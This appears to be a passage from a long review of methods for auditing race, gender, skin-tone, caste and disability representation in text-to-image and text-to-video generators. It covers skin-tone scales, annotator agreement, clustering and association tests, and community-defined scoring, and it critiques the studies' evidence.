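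Both parts of the correction could introduce new errors. Evening out the contrast changes L*, one of the values being measured. The brightest part of the background might be a yellow lamp or an orange sky, and treating it as white would make the skin too blue. The researcher checked the corrected images by eye and reports that most looked more consistent. The paper gives no uncorrected measurements for comparison, though the images and code are public.

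The software then selected the skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. It sorted the skin pixels into four clusters of similar colours and combined the largest clusters until they covered at least 36% of the skin. This reduces the influence of glare and deep shadow compared with averaging every pixel. It then matched the resulting colour to the nearest tone on the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales.

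| Prompt | Women, GPT Image | Women, Gemini | Mean Monk tone, GPT Image | Mean Monk tone, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% | 3.42 | 4.49 |

The comparison between GPT Image and Gemini looks like a good example of skin tone revealing a difference that race labels miss. Gemini's people were on average about one tone darker on the Monk scale than GPT Image's. On the Fitzpatrick scale, about 92% of GPT Image's people had the two lightest skin types, compared with 55% of Gemini's. Yet DeepFace, an automated labeller, classified 97% of GPT Image's people and 96% of Gemini's as White.

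Make-up could explain some of the difference. The researcher noticed that the generators often gave women blusher and warm-toned make-up on their cheeks, which the software counted as skin, and Gemini showed far more women. But it probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT Image showed mostly women for "someone" and almost only men for "a human being", yet its average tone was slightly lighter for "someone". Gemini's people were also about one tone darker than GPT Image's for "someone", even though both generators showed mostly women.

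A more serious problem is that the skin tones and race labels are hard to reconcile. DeepFace labelled 38 of GPT Image's people as Black, but the tone measurements put only about four of all 1,600 people at Fitzpatrick Type IV or darker, so at least 34 of the 38 must have measured as Type III or lighter. For Gemini, about 245 people measured as Type IV or darker, but DeepFace labelled only 65 as anything other than White. DeepFace therefore labelled at least 180 people with medium or dark measured skin as White.

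This many mismatches between race labels and skin tones suggest that the labels, the tone measurements or both were often wrong, even though some Black people have light skin and some White people are tanned. The finding that both generators rarely showed dark skin is more reliable, because the two methods agree on it. None of the people generated by GPT Image and only about 2% of those generated by Gemini had Type V or VI skin, and DeepFace labelled very few people Black. The one-tone gap between the generators is less certain, because it depends on a correction that no one has tested against human judgements.

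### How well people agree on skin tone

People can also judge skin tone, and they are used to allowing for lighting. Schumann and colleagues tested how consistently people judge skin tone, using 1,515 photographs of 19 people whose skin covered all ten Monk tones. The photographs showed them in different poses and in good and bad lighting. Monk, one of the researchers, assigned each person a tone, which the team treated as correct.

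The first annotators were ten professional photographers, five in India and five in the United States. The researchers had also considered dermatologists, but in a pilot study they tended to guess at the colour of skin hidden under clothing. Each photographer labelled a well-lit picture of each person and, about a week later, a badly lit one. The median label was within one tone of Monk's in 88.9% of cases for the Indian group and 83.4% for the American group.

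The two groups differed significantly on three pictures, including both pictures of one person whom the Indian photographers tended to see as lighter. This is weak evidence of a regional difference, because the team made 36 comparisons and chance alone would produce about two significant results.

In the much larger main study, five trained annotators in each of five countries (Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines) labelled each photograph. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the labels that comes from differences between the people pictured. Within the five countries, this correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers combined all the countries, the median label was within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. The average distance from Monk's labels was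 0.78 tones in both good and bad lighting, far less than the 2.25 tones for Cho and colleagues' software, although the two studies used different images and reference labels.

Annotators' region affected their labels, including when they labelled 86,809 faces in ordinary online photographs, though with so many faces even a small difference would be statistically significant. Regional differences matter because, unlike random errors, they don't cancel out over a large batch of images. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two annotators from each of five regions, for a total of at least ten labels per image.

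The results show that trained people can learn to use the scale much as Monk intended, but not that Monk's labels are objectively right, since no one measured the 19 people's skin with an instrument.

Agreement was weaker in *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), in which 683 crowd workers in the United States labelled the gender, age and Monk skin tone of people in Google and Bing image search results. Fleiss' kappa was 0.81 to 0.85 for gender but only 0.44 to 0.52 for skin tone, even though the calculation for tone penalised near misses less than large disagreements. The skin tone values are about as low as the kappa for Hispanic faces in Mucher and colleagues' audit, although the images and exact calculations were different.

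The mix of faces may explain part of the gap between the two studies. About two thirds of the search results had one of the three lightest tones, whereas Schumann and colleagues chose people from across the scale. If annotators' errors have a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation will be about 0.89 when faces are spread evenly over all ten tones, but only about 0.40 when they are spread evenly over tones 2, 3 and 4. Annotators will therefore look less reliable when a generator shows mostly light-skinned people. This can't be the only reason for the gap, because agreement stayed high on the ordinary online photographs, which were also strongly skewed towards light skin. Training probably helped too.

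### What else affects the labels

Barrett and colleagues tested whether the design of the task changes people's answers. They asked 165 annotators in the United States to label the skin tone in six images each. Annotators used either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk scale, ordered from light to dark or from dark to light. Some labelled portraits, while others labelled medical pictures of skin conditions that showed no face or only part of one. Annotators marked the lowest and highest tones they thought plausible, so a wider range meant they were less certain.

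Neither the choice of scale nor the order of its swatches had a significant effect on whether annotators agreed with one another. But annotators were generally more certain, giving narrower ranges, when the scale ran from dark to light, except when they used the Fitzpatrick scale on the medical pictures. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the less familiar order made people think harder, or that it suited the tool, which asked for the lower end of the range first.

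Barrett and colleagues also found that annotators' own skin tone had no significant effect, but Gleason and colleagues found that workers with darker skin tended to choose darker labels (a correlation of 0.21). These results are compatible, because a correlation that small would explain only about 4% of the variation in labels, and the strongest relationship that Barrett and colleagues saw in any condition explained 10%. Their study had fewer annotators, 78% of whom were White, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Such an effect would matter in practice because crowd workers in both studies tended to have light skin.

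The type of image had the clearest influence on agreement, with annotators agreeing more on portraits than on the medical pictures. Faces may be easier to judge, but Barrett and colleagues raise the possibility that annotators guess the person's race from the face and then choose a tone that fits. If so, some of the agreement on skin tone comes from shared ideas about race.

Other experiments show that race can influence how people see colour. In *Colored Perceptions*, Garcia and Abascal (2016) asked people to rate the skin colour of the same faces shown with different names. A significant share rated a face as darker when it had a distinctively Hispanic name, and names had a stronger effect on ratings of men. Facial features can have a similar effect. *Hearing in color*, by Lyngs, Cohen and colleagues, describes an earlier American experiment in which people saw faces with stereotypically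 White features as lighter than equally bright faces with stereotypically Black features.

Auditors can keep names from influencing skin tone ratings by hiding the prompt. An annotator who knows that an image came from "A person with the last name Garcia" might choose a darker tone than one who sees only the face. Hiding the face would remove the effect of facial features, but Barrett and colleagues' results suggest it would also reduce agreement among annotators.

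Researchers sometimes confuse skin tone with race. Monk (2021) writes that people in the United States have long used the words "race" and "color" interchangeably. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers that labelled skin tone. Four used racial groups as the tones, including one with a category called "Asian-skin". Only nine of the 50 fully described their labelling process, analysed its uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone.

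### What skin tone misses and what it catches

Skin tone can't separate groups with similar skin, as Kärkkäinen and Joo found with East Asian and White faces, so an audit that measures only skin tone can miss different stereotypes about those groups. Suppose a generator shows South Asian people mostly as programmers and Latino people mostly as farm workers. If the two groups have the same range of skin tones, the average tone could be the same for both jobs, and the audit would miss the pattern. For the same reason, Cho and colleagues' finding that skin tone hardly varied between professions wouldn't show that the generators treated racial groups equally, even if the measurements were perfect.

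Skin tone also lacks an obvious reference distribution. The US census doesn't record it, so auditors can't compare the skin tones of generated lawyers with those of real lawyers. Two studies used baselines that don't describe a real population. Cho and colleagues used equal shares of all ten tones, while Gleason and colleagues compared averages with 5.5, the midpoint of the Monk scale, because they had no population figures.

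Measuring skin tone can reveal bias within a racial group. In the United States, research links skin tone to wages, education and health within the same minority group, and employment law bans discrimination by colour as well as by race. If a generator shows the right number of Black lawyers but gives nearly all of them light skin, an audit that counts only race will miss the bias. This is a realistic concern, since Mucher and colleagues found that skin tone varied between generators for faces with the same race label. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* also cites Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that image generators given pictures of Black people lightened their skin when the prompt mentioned a national identity.

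To detect this kind of lightening, auditors usually need race labels as well. If the average Monk tone of the lawyers a generator depicts falls from 4 one year to 3 the next, the generator might be showing fewer Black lawyers, or the same number with lighter skin. Auditors can't tell which from skin tone alone, but they can by comparing the average tone within each perceived race across the two years.

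## The case for comparing images without labelling identity

Skin tone scales replace racial groups with colours, but someone still has to assign a tone to every face. Luccioni and colleagues wanted to measure bias without labelling the people pictured. They argue that fictional people have no inherent gender or ethnicity. The images still contain features that viewers "interpret as social markers", but the researchers doubt that anyone could list those features in advance. They compare the images with each other instead, checking, for example, which other images a picture of a lawyer resembles.

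### How Stable Bias sorts images into clusters

The researchers first generated images to compare against, using prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". They combined four gender options ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and the unspecified "person") with 17 ethnicity options, including one that left ethnicity unspecified. They ran each of the 68 prompts ten times on each of three generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2), which produced 2,040 identity images.

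They then generated images of professions with prompts that named no group, such as "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician". The first version of the study used 150 professions, alone and with each of 20 adjectives such as "ambitious". That added 94,500 images, for a total of 96,540. The published version kept 146 of the professions.

To compare the images, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar images get similar lists. They asked BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, "What word best describes this person's appearance?" For this step, they ignored the answer and kept the numbers BLIP computed while processing the question and image together. The question focused the embedding on the person instead of the background.

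A clustering program sorted the 2,040 identity images into 24 clusters. It started with each image in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups that, when combined, added least to the spread within groups. The researchers described each cluster by the most frequent words in its prompts, then assigned every profession image to the nearest cluster. The table shows six of the 24 clusters, and "none" means the prompt left out the gender or ethnicity.

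| Cluster | Main ethnicity words | Main gender words | Share of profession images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Caucasian, White, none, Latinx | none, man | 40.1% |
| 15 | White, Caucasian, none, First Nations | woman, non-binary | 12.6% |
| 13 | Latinx, Hispanic, Latino, none | woman, none | 7.5% |
| 22 | Southeast Asian, Black, Indigenous, Multiracial | none, man | 3.1% |
| 1 | Black, African American, Multiracial, none | woman, non-binary | 2.7% |
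| 3 | Black, African American, Multiracial, Pacific Islander | man, none | 1.9% |

Clusters can capture more than one look within a group. When the researchers used 48 clusters, "Latinx" and "woman" were the most common words in two of them, but the people in those two clusters had different skin tones and types of hair. An auditor who uses clusters also doesn't have to decide whether a face looks Hispanic, the judgement that annotators in the University of Virginia audit found hardest.

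### What the clusters showed

Luccioni and colleagues ranked the professions by the percentage of US workers who are women and divided the list into five equal parts. For each part, they calculated the share of images that fell into clusters featuring the word "woman". They did the same for Black workers and clusters featuring "Black".

| Professions, from lowest to highest share of the group | Women: US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DALL-E 2 | Black people: US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DALL-E 2 |
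|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 1.4% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Second | 26.5% | 15.2% | 2.8% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Middle | 47.1% | 32.2% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Fourth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 21.6% | 14.4% | 11.2% | 5.3% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 56.3% | 22.1% | 16.8% | 4.5% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce's share of women in jobs done almost entirely by men or by women, but it showed too few women in mixed professions. DALL-E 2 showed too few women across all professions, and its share of images in the "Black" clusters was almost the same in professions with many Black workers as in those with few. In an analysis with 12 clusters, over 97% of DALL-E 2's CEOs and directors fell into the cluster whose prompts mostly mentioned White people and men. All three generators are long out of date, but *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*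 found that two much newer ones still mostly showed people whom software labelled White.

The researchers also had software write captions for the profession images and counted gendered words. Among captions with such words, 38% mentioned women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. Averaging the cluster results over the five groups of professions gives 39%, 34% and 18%. This close match suggests that the clusters capture what people see as gender, and that labelling the images male or female would have produced much the same overall share of women.

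### Where the categories come back in

The method never labels an individual lawyer, but it relies on named groups from the first step. The ethnicity words came from the US census, with synonyms added, so the clusters start from a North American list. The clusters also reflect how the generators depict those words. If a generator depicts "a Black woman" in a stereotyped way, a generated Black lawyer who doesn't fit the stereotype may be placed in another cluster.

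Group names also influenced the choice of embedding. The researchers compared BLIP with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, by measuring how mixed the identity words were within each cluster. With 24 clusters, the average entropy was 1.49 for BLIP and 1.6 for CLIP (lower means less mixed). An embedding that grouped people mainly by age would have scored badly on this test. The clusters separate gender and ethnicity partly because the researchers picked an embedding that separates them.

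Comparing the results with the US workforce also requires deciding which clusters count as "woman" or "Black". Luccioni and colleagues counted a cluster as Black if "Black" was among its four main ethnicity words. By this rule, cluster 22 counts, although its first word is "Southeast Asian". It contains about 40% of the profession images in the three Black clusters shown above. A picture of a Southeast Asian man could therefore count towards the share of Black workers, so the images may underrepresent Black people more than the table suggests.

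Clusters can also reflect a generator's style. In the 48-cluster version, DALL-E 2 produced 97% of the images in one cluster of mostly Latina women. If Stable Diffusion generated an image of a similar woman in a different style, that image might fall into a different cluster.

Other researchers have tried to avoid naming groups in the prompts, but they tend to use the names later. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) divides generated faces into two clusters, which turn out to match gender, and then splits these further. It steers the generator to draw more evenly from all the clusters. To show that this works, the paper reports that the share of men in one set of images rose from 22% to 44%, a measurement that requires gender labels.

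*MineTheGap* (2025) looks for missing content instead. A language model writes variations on a prompt, the generator produces one image from the original prompt for each variation, and software scores how well each text matches each image. For example, one variation of "a lawyer" might be "an elderly lawyer in a wheelchair". If no image matches it well, the generator has left out one reading of the prompt. Nobody has to list groups in advance, but the language model's variations take the place of a list. If it never writes "a Black lawyer", this score can't show that Black lawyers are missing.

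Some tools leave the labelling to the viewer. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) combines a generator's images for one prompt into a single portrait by taking the median value of each pixel. In its study of 291 people, these portraits conveyed bias as well as data tables did and took less time to view. Luccioni and colleagues made a similar tool that averages faces, where a blurrier average suggests more variety. But viewers who see a White man in the portrait have supplied the race and gender themselves. A median also tends to hide minorities, so 60 men and 40 women could produce a portrait much like that of 95 men and 5 women.

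### How association tests work

Association tests measure whether images of a job look more like one named group than another. They are based on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts. Researchers adapted the idea to embeddings of words and then of images. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* extends the method to video, using 3,660 five-second clips from OpenAI's Sora in 122 sets of 30.

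The researchers used CLIP to embed 20 frames from each clip and averaged the results. They then compared each clip with two sets of reference clips using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If E is a clip of a lawyer, A is the set of clips of men and B is the set of clips of women, the lawyer's score is

s(E, A, B) = average cos(E, a) − average cos(E, b)

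where a runs over the clips of men and b over the clips of women. A positive score means that the lawyer looks more like the men. The effect size for all 30 lawyers is

d = average of s / standard deviation of s

When the researchers compared two sets of clips, such as clips of men and clips of women, they divided the difference between the sets' average scores by the standard deviation across both sets. By convention, a result of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

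An effect size depends on how consistent the scores are as well as on their average, so it can't be read as a share of people. If the lawyers' average score is 0.020 and the standard deviation is 0.025, d is 0.8. If another generator's lawyers average only 0.010 but have a standard deviation of 0.005, d is 2.0. The second generator gets the larger effect size even though its lawyers are, on average, closer to the men by a smaller margin.

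### What VEAT found in Sora's videos

The researchers first tested associations that most people share. Flowers were closer than insects to clips of pleasant things (d = 1.54), and musical instruments were closer than weapons (d = 1.18). Effect sizes also had a correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings of ten kinds of scene. All ten were at the pleasant or unpleasant extremes, such as beaches and war, so this is a fairly easy test.

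Clips of White people were closer to the pleasant clips than clips of Black people were (d = 1.13), and clips of women were closer than clips of men (d = 1.07). Clips of Black women and White women did not differ significantly.

The main tests covered 17 occupations and seven awards (the six Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award for computing). An occupation's clips resembled clips of men more closely when more of its workers were men (a correlation of 0.93), and resembled clips of White people more closely when a higher percentage of its workers were White (0.83). Even the clips for the five occupations chosen for their association with Black workers, such as janitor and bus driver, were slightly closer to the clips of White people, with an average d of 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the five White-associated occupations.

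For the awards, the correlations were 0.88 for gender and 0.99 for race. The race correlation is less impressive than it looks because it depends heavily on the Literature Prize, which had four Black winners, and especially on the Peace Prize, which had 12. Four of the other awards had no Black winners, and a fifth had one.

To check the results, annotators counted the men and White people in each set of clips. For occupations and awards with significant effects, their counts pointed in the same direction as CLIP's measurements, but this doesn't show that the effect sizes are right. The researchers also made 30 clips with more realistic scenes, such as a librarian eating lunch, covering four occupations and two awards. Three annotators labelled each clip, with a Fleiss' kappa of 1 for gender and 0.83 for race in clips associated with White people. The results broadly matched the original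 findings, but there were only five clips for each occupation or award.

The clips of doctors show how an association test can miss bias that a simple count of men and women would reveal immediately. Annotators saw men in more than 27 of the 30 clips, yet the effect size for gender was −0.04, practically zero. The researchers attribute this to clothing. CLIP embeds the whole frame, including a doctor's coat, so similarities in dress can cancel out similarities in gender. When they replaced the reference clips with clips of male and female doctors, the effect size rose above 0.8.

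### A prompt meant to reduce bias

The researchers then added an instruction to the occupation and award prompts: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." They also tried replacing "output" with "response". Both versions made the clips look more like the clips of women and Black people, whatever the starting point. This reduced the effect sizes for jobs associated with men or White people. But the clips of Peace Prize winners, which were already slightly closer to those of women (d = −0.10), moved further in that direction, to −0.23 with one version and −0.26 with the other.

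Several occupations associated with Black workers, including janitors and postal workers, shifted from being closer to White people to being closer to Black people. The researchers call this shift a worsening of bias because it strengthens a stereotype about who does these jobs. The paper gives inconsistent counts of the occupations that became more associated with Black people, two in the abstract and all five in the discussion.

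The results show that the instruction moved the clips towards Black people, but not whether Sora now shows too many Black janitors. An effect size of zero means that the clips resemble both groups equally, not that they show equal numbers of each. It also doesn't correspond to the workforce, in which about 18% of janitors are Black. To find out whether Sora shows too many, auditors would have to count the Black janitors in the clips and choose a reference distribution.

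### The labels and biases behind the comparison

VEAT doesn't label the lawyers in its main measurement, but it needs named groups to compare them with. Each test covers only two groups, so a test using Black and White people doesn't measure the lawyers' resemblance to Asian people.

Reference photographs can bring in identity labels assigned by other people. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) used 50 photographs per group from FairFace, whose race labels come from annotators. As expected, CLIP matched "beard" more strongly with the photographs of men. It matched "person" about equally with Latino and White people, which the paper took as a sign that CLIP was working properly. But people often can't tell these two groups apart, and a model that couldn't do so would give the same result.

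The embedding model can also be biased. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) found that CLIP's image embeddings link the idea of a career with men. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a question-answering model built on CLIP that identified 97% of White people as American but only 3% of Asian people. If Sora's lawyers score closer to men, some of the effect could come from CLIP. Switching models may change the size of an effect. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compared generated faces with "attractive" and "unattractive" reference faces. Faces from prompts with positive traits were closer to the attractive ones under both CLIP and ArcFace, a face recognition model, but the effect was stronger with CLIP.

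An audit that uses CLIP to measure images from an older generator might also miss biases that the generator and CLIP share. Developers used CLIP to guide the training of both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and CLIP's makers have not disclosed its training data.

### The dispute over categories learned from data

Before image generators became popular, researchers had already argued over whether software should find its own groups. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) describe a dilemma for designers of software that allocates resources, such as loans, to real people. Designers who ignore race will let their software reproduce existing inequality, but those who use racial categories treat them as natural facts about people and help to keep an unequal system in place.

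They propose deriving "race-like" groups from patterns of segregation. For each neighbourhood, software would add up data on the residents' appearance, social class and national origin. It would then use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the combination of traits that varies most between neighbourhoods. Each person would get a score on that combination, and a cut-off would divide people into groups. Designers could use these groups in place of race when checking whether software is fair. A similar method would use social connections instead of neighbourhoods.

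The groups would adapt to each place and change as segregation changed. Benthall and Haynes didn't build or test the system, and they acknowledge that its groups might not match recognised races. In that case, critics could say that the system doesn't address racial inequality. But Benthall and Haynes would welcome the discovery of a form of segregation that nobody had named.

Hanna and colleagues agree with this criticism of racial categories but think that replacing race with inferred groups would be "a grave error". Race is socially constructed, but people still use it to sort one another, and it affects their lives. Measuring something else would avoid that problem rather than address it. They add that groups based on housing segregation might make little sense in a study of schools or criminal justice. People would also interpret race-like groups as race, as customers of genetic ancestry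 tests do despite scientists' warnings.

Benthall and Haynes' method can't carry over directly to generated images, because a generated lawyer has no neighbourhood, income or ancestors. Software can analyse only the picture, and the largest difference between pictures might be the lighting or the background. Their reason for looking beyond familiar lists of categories still applies. A generator might give every scientist glasses and every cleaner a tired expression, and an audit of race and gender would miss both. They also point out that users can see race in a system's output even when the system never mentions it, as happens with a neutral prompt.

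Hanna and colleagues' main objection carries over better to generated images, because viewers sort the people in them by race too. Their point about reinterpretation also applies, since Luccioni and colleagues say that cluster 4 tends to contain images from prompts describing White men. But Stable Bias doesn't quite make the error Hanna and colleagues describe, because it uses the names of groups to interpret the clusters. The objection applies more strongly to an audit that only reports unnamed clusters.

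### What comparisons can show without group names

Even unnamed clusters can show that a generator depicts two jobs differently. Suppose 100 images of CEOs and 100 of cleaners fall into four clusters.

| Cluster | CEOs | Cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 20 |
| Q | 10 | 50 |
| R | 5 | 20 |
| S | 5 | 10 |

The TVD between the two jobs is ½ × (0.60 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.60, which means the generator largely separates CEOs from cleaners by appearance. The formula has the same form as the usual measure of housing segregation, which Benthall and Haynes discuss, with clusters in place of neighbourhoods. But the TVD would be 0.60 whether cluster P contained White men, Black women or people in suits.

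Auditors can also compare images to measure how a generator responds to a group's name, without labelling anyone in the output. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compares images from a neutral prompt with images from masculine and feminine versions of it. It concludes that gender bias begins in the embedding of the prompt's text and carries through to the image. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) measures how adding words such as "Asian" to a prompt changes generated objects such as cars, which have no race or gender to label.

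Clusters are particularly useful for detecting a narrow range of images. In the first version of Stable Bias, the identity images were spread almost evenly over 12 clusters, with an entropy of 3.35 to 3.43 bits out of a possible 3.58. The entropy of the profession images was only 2.30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.86 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 1.36 for DALL-E 2. Images spread evenly over about 5, 3.6 and 2.6 clusters would have the same entropies. All three generators could therefore produce a much wider range of people than they did by default. The order of the three stayed the same with 48 clusters and with CLIP in place of BLIP.

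Low variety doesn't show who is missing, though, and similarity scores alone don't show which group a generator depicts most uniformly, so Mucher and colleagues needed race labels for their similarity test. In Stable Bias, none of DALL-E 2's 210 images of laboratory technicians fell into cluster 1. This is evidence that DALL-E 2 left out Black women only because the main words in that cluster's prompts were "woman" and "Black".

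## The case for letting depicted communities set the criteria

Even when nobody labels the people in the images, researchers decide what to compare. Luccioni and colleagues chose the identity words for their prompts, then picked the embedding that best separated them. Supporters of the fourth view would give these decisions to the people depicted. They argue that members of a community know which distinctions matter and notice mistakes that outsiders miss. For example, a blind teacher in Kenya might object that a pupil's hands are in the wrong place on a Braille machine. On this view, auditors should ask the community what makes a picture good or bad before measuring anything.

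### What East Asian users noticed

Lan, An and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Far East*, asked 36 people (20 Chinese, 9 Korean and 7 Japanese), 25 of them women, to audit DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. Each participant used all three generators to draw "an attractive East Asian woman", writing their own prompts in English with the help of suggested keywords. In an interview, they then went through their images one by one and explained any bias they saw.

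The participants made 675 images and were satisfied with 43.7% of them. Two researchers sorted the participants' complaints into 18 perceived biases, which fell into four patterns.

| Pattern | Reports | Perceived biases |
|---|---|---|
| Westernization | 144 | Western-style make-up, bony or sharp face, eyes, nose, lips, tanned or dark skin, big smile |
| Sexualization and feminization | 64 | Revealing clothing, porcelain skin, youth, dull eyes, harsh gaze, slenderness, long hair |
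| Overuse or misuse of cultural symbols | 63 | Ancient or exotic symbols, mixed-up East Asian cultures, scenes unlike real life |
| Racial stereotype | 13 | Slanted eyes |

Counting "Asian" faces would have missed nearly all of this. The task was to draw East Asian women, so nearly 100% of the images from a generator that followed the request would be counted as Asian and female. The count would show little difference between Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, yet participants were satisfied with 52.7% of Midjourney's images and only 14.4% of Stable Diffusion's.

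A longer list of groups wouldn't help much either. One participant asked for a Japanese woman and got one in what looked like Chinese dress. An audit using FairFace's "East Asian" category wouldn't catch this, because the category covers both countries. Another participant asked for a Japanese mother playing with her children and got a woman in a kimono, though mothers don't usually wear kimonos to the park. A Chinese participant tried "plump", "chubby" and "80kg", but the generator kept drawing slim women.

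The figures in the table count complaints, so they don't show what share of images had each fault. The participants were all university-educated, with an average age of 23. The word "attractive" probably steered them towards standards of beauty, so an audit of images of Korean doctors might produce different complaints.

### Caste and other local distinctions

The usual category lists omit some distinctions that matter a great deal locally. Caste, for example, is a social rank that people in South Asia inherit. In the Hindu system, Brahmins are at the top, while Dalits, whom others once called "untouchables", fall below all four main ranks. India's constitution protects people from caste discrimination, but neither the US census groups nor FairFace's seven categories include caste. Annotators also can't tell a person's caste from their face.

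Ghosh (2024), in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, named castes in prompts for Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to score how similar 100 images for each caste were to 100 images for "Indian person". The scores were 0.71 to 0.77 for high-caste prompts and 0.37 to 0.63 for prompts naming oppressed groups, so the default Indian looked more like a high-caste one. Images of Dalits often showed crowds at a protest. In an example from *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025), a Brahmin professor sits in a classroom while a Dalit professor teaches outdoors, with students on the ground. An audit of race would record both professors as Indian or Asian.

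In *Beyond Categories of Caste*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that adding castes to the list of categories wouldn't be enough. They see caste as a relationship that shows in who does which work, who eats with whom and who leads the prayers. In December 2025, they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 16 names, some typical of upper or lower castes and others with an ambiguous surname or none. They requested pictures of six everyday activities, with each name alone and in every possible pair, 1,536 images in all.

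One lower-caste name produced an image of a street cleaner with a broom, while an upper-caste name produced a smiling woman on a clean street with flowers. In pictures of two people eating, the upper-caste woman ate alone in a tidy home and a lower-caste person ate in a village shack. Another image had a banner identifying the neighbourhood as a colony for Bhangis, a lower-caste community. Counting lower-caste figures would not capture any of these details.

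The argument is plausible, but the evidence consists of the researchers' interpretations of selected images. They made only one image for each combination of names and prompt, which makes it hard to separate a pattern from chance. When Gemini showed a person without a surname doing fishery work, they saw a caste role, and when it showed another standing idle, they saw a judgement of that person's worth. It is hard to think of a picture that would have counted against their theory. A stronger test would generate many images per name, hide the names from annotators and count how often brooms or shacks appear.

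In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues drew criteria from focus groups with 36 people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, who suggested prompts and then discussed images from four generators. Bangladeshi participants objected to saris in Indian styles and to Hindi text in images for "Bangladeshi Language Day". A Dalit academic pointed out that a picture of a Dalit family celebrating Diwali showed upper-caste customs. Annotators who didn't know these differences could easily have labelled the images as correct. The researchers still chose which images participants saw, so they call the study "community-centered" and not participatory.

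### How a Community Scorer works

Interviews and focus groups can cover only a small number of images. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a study from Microsoft Research and other institutions, describes a four-step method for automating a community's judgement. The researchers worked with an organisation for blind and low-vision people in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for people with dwarfism in the United States.

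1. Each organisation builds a library of 400 photographs that show its community as it wants to be seen. It sorts them into themes, such as education and employment, and writes a description of each.
2. The researchers take 100 of the descriptions and run them on Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT Image 1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which gives about 300 images per community. They chose generators of varying quality so that the images would include both good and bad depictions.
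3. One person whom the organisation has designated, the community lead, rates every image from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) for how well it represents the community.
4. The researchers train Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that processes images and text, to predict the lead's ratings.

The trained model is the Community Scorer. It takes a new image and its prompt and gives a rating from 1 to 5.

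The researchers first asked leads which of two images was better. The leads struggled when, for instance, one image made a disabled person look childish and the other left out the disability. They also couldn't consistently separate poor representation from poor image quality, so the researchers settled on one overall rating. A single rating lets leads decide what matters most, but a low score doesn't show what is wrong with an image, and a generator might score better partly because it draws hands or equipment more cleanly.

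*Terms of Care* (2026), a related project with the same organisations, describes how three disability communities wrote their own licences for their image collections. This gives them a say in how others use the photographs, as well as in what counts as a good picture.

### How closely the scorers match the leads

To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts per community, such as "A blind person cooking", and had the same leads rate 90 to 120 of the resulting images. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how the lead and the scorer order each pair of images. Tau is 1 if they always agree on the order, 0 if there is no relationship, and negative if they tend to disagree.

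| Method | Blind and low vision, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between image and prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 (general human preferences) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore (a model's rating of the match) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| CAIRE (cultural relevance) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 without the lead's ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
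| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.50 would mean the scorer and the lead ordered 75% of pairs the same way. A tau of 0.22 would mean they agreed on 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The Community Scorer had the highest tau for every community, but the evidence only partly supports the paper abstract's claim that the scorers are significantly better than widely used metrics. After correction for multiple tests, the scorers were significantly better than untrained Phi-4 for all three communities, but their lead over LLaVAScore wasn't significant for any of them. Most of the standard metrics are also easy to beat, because they weren't designed to judge how well an image represents a community.

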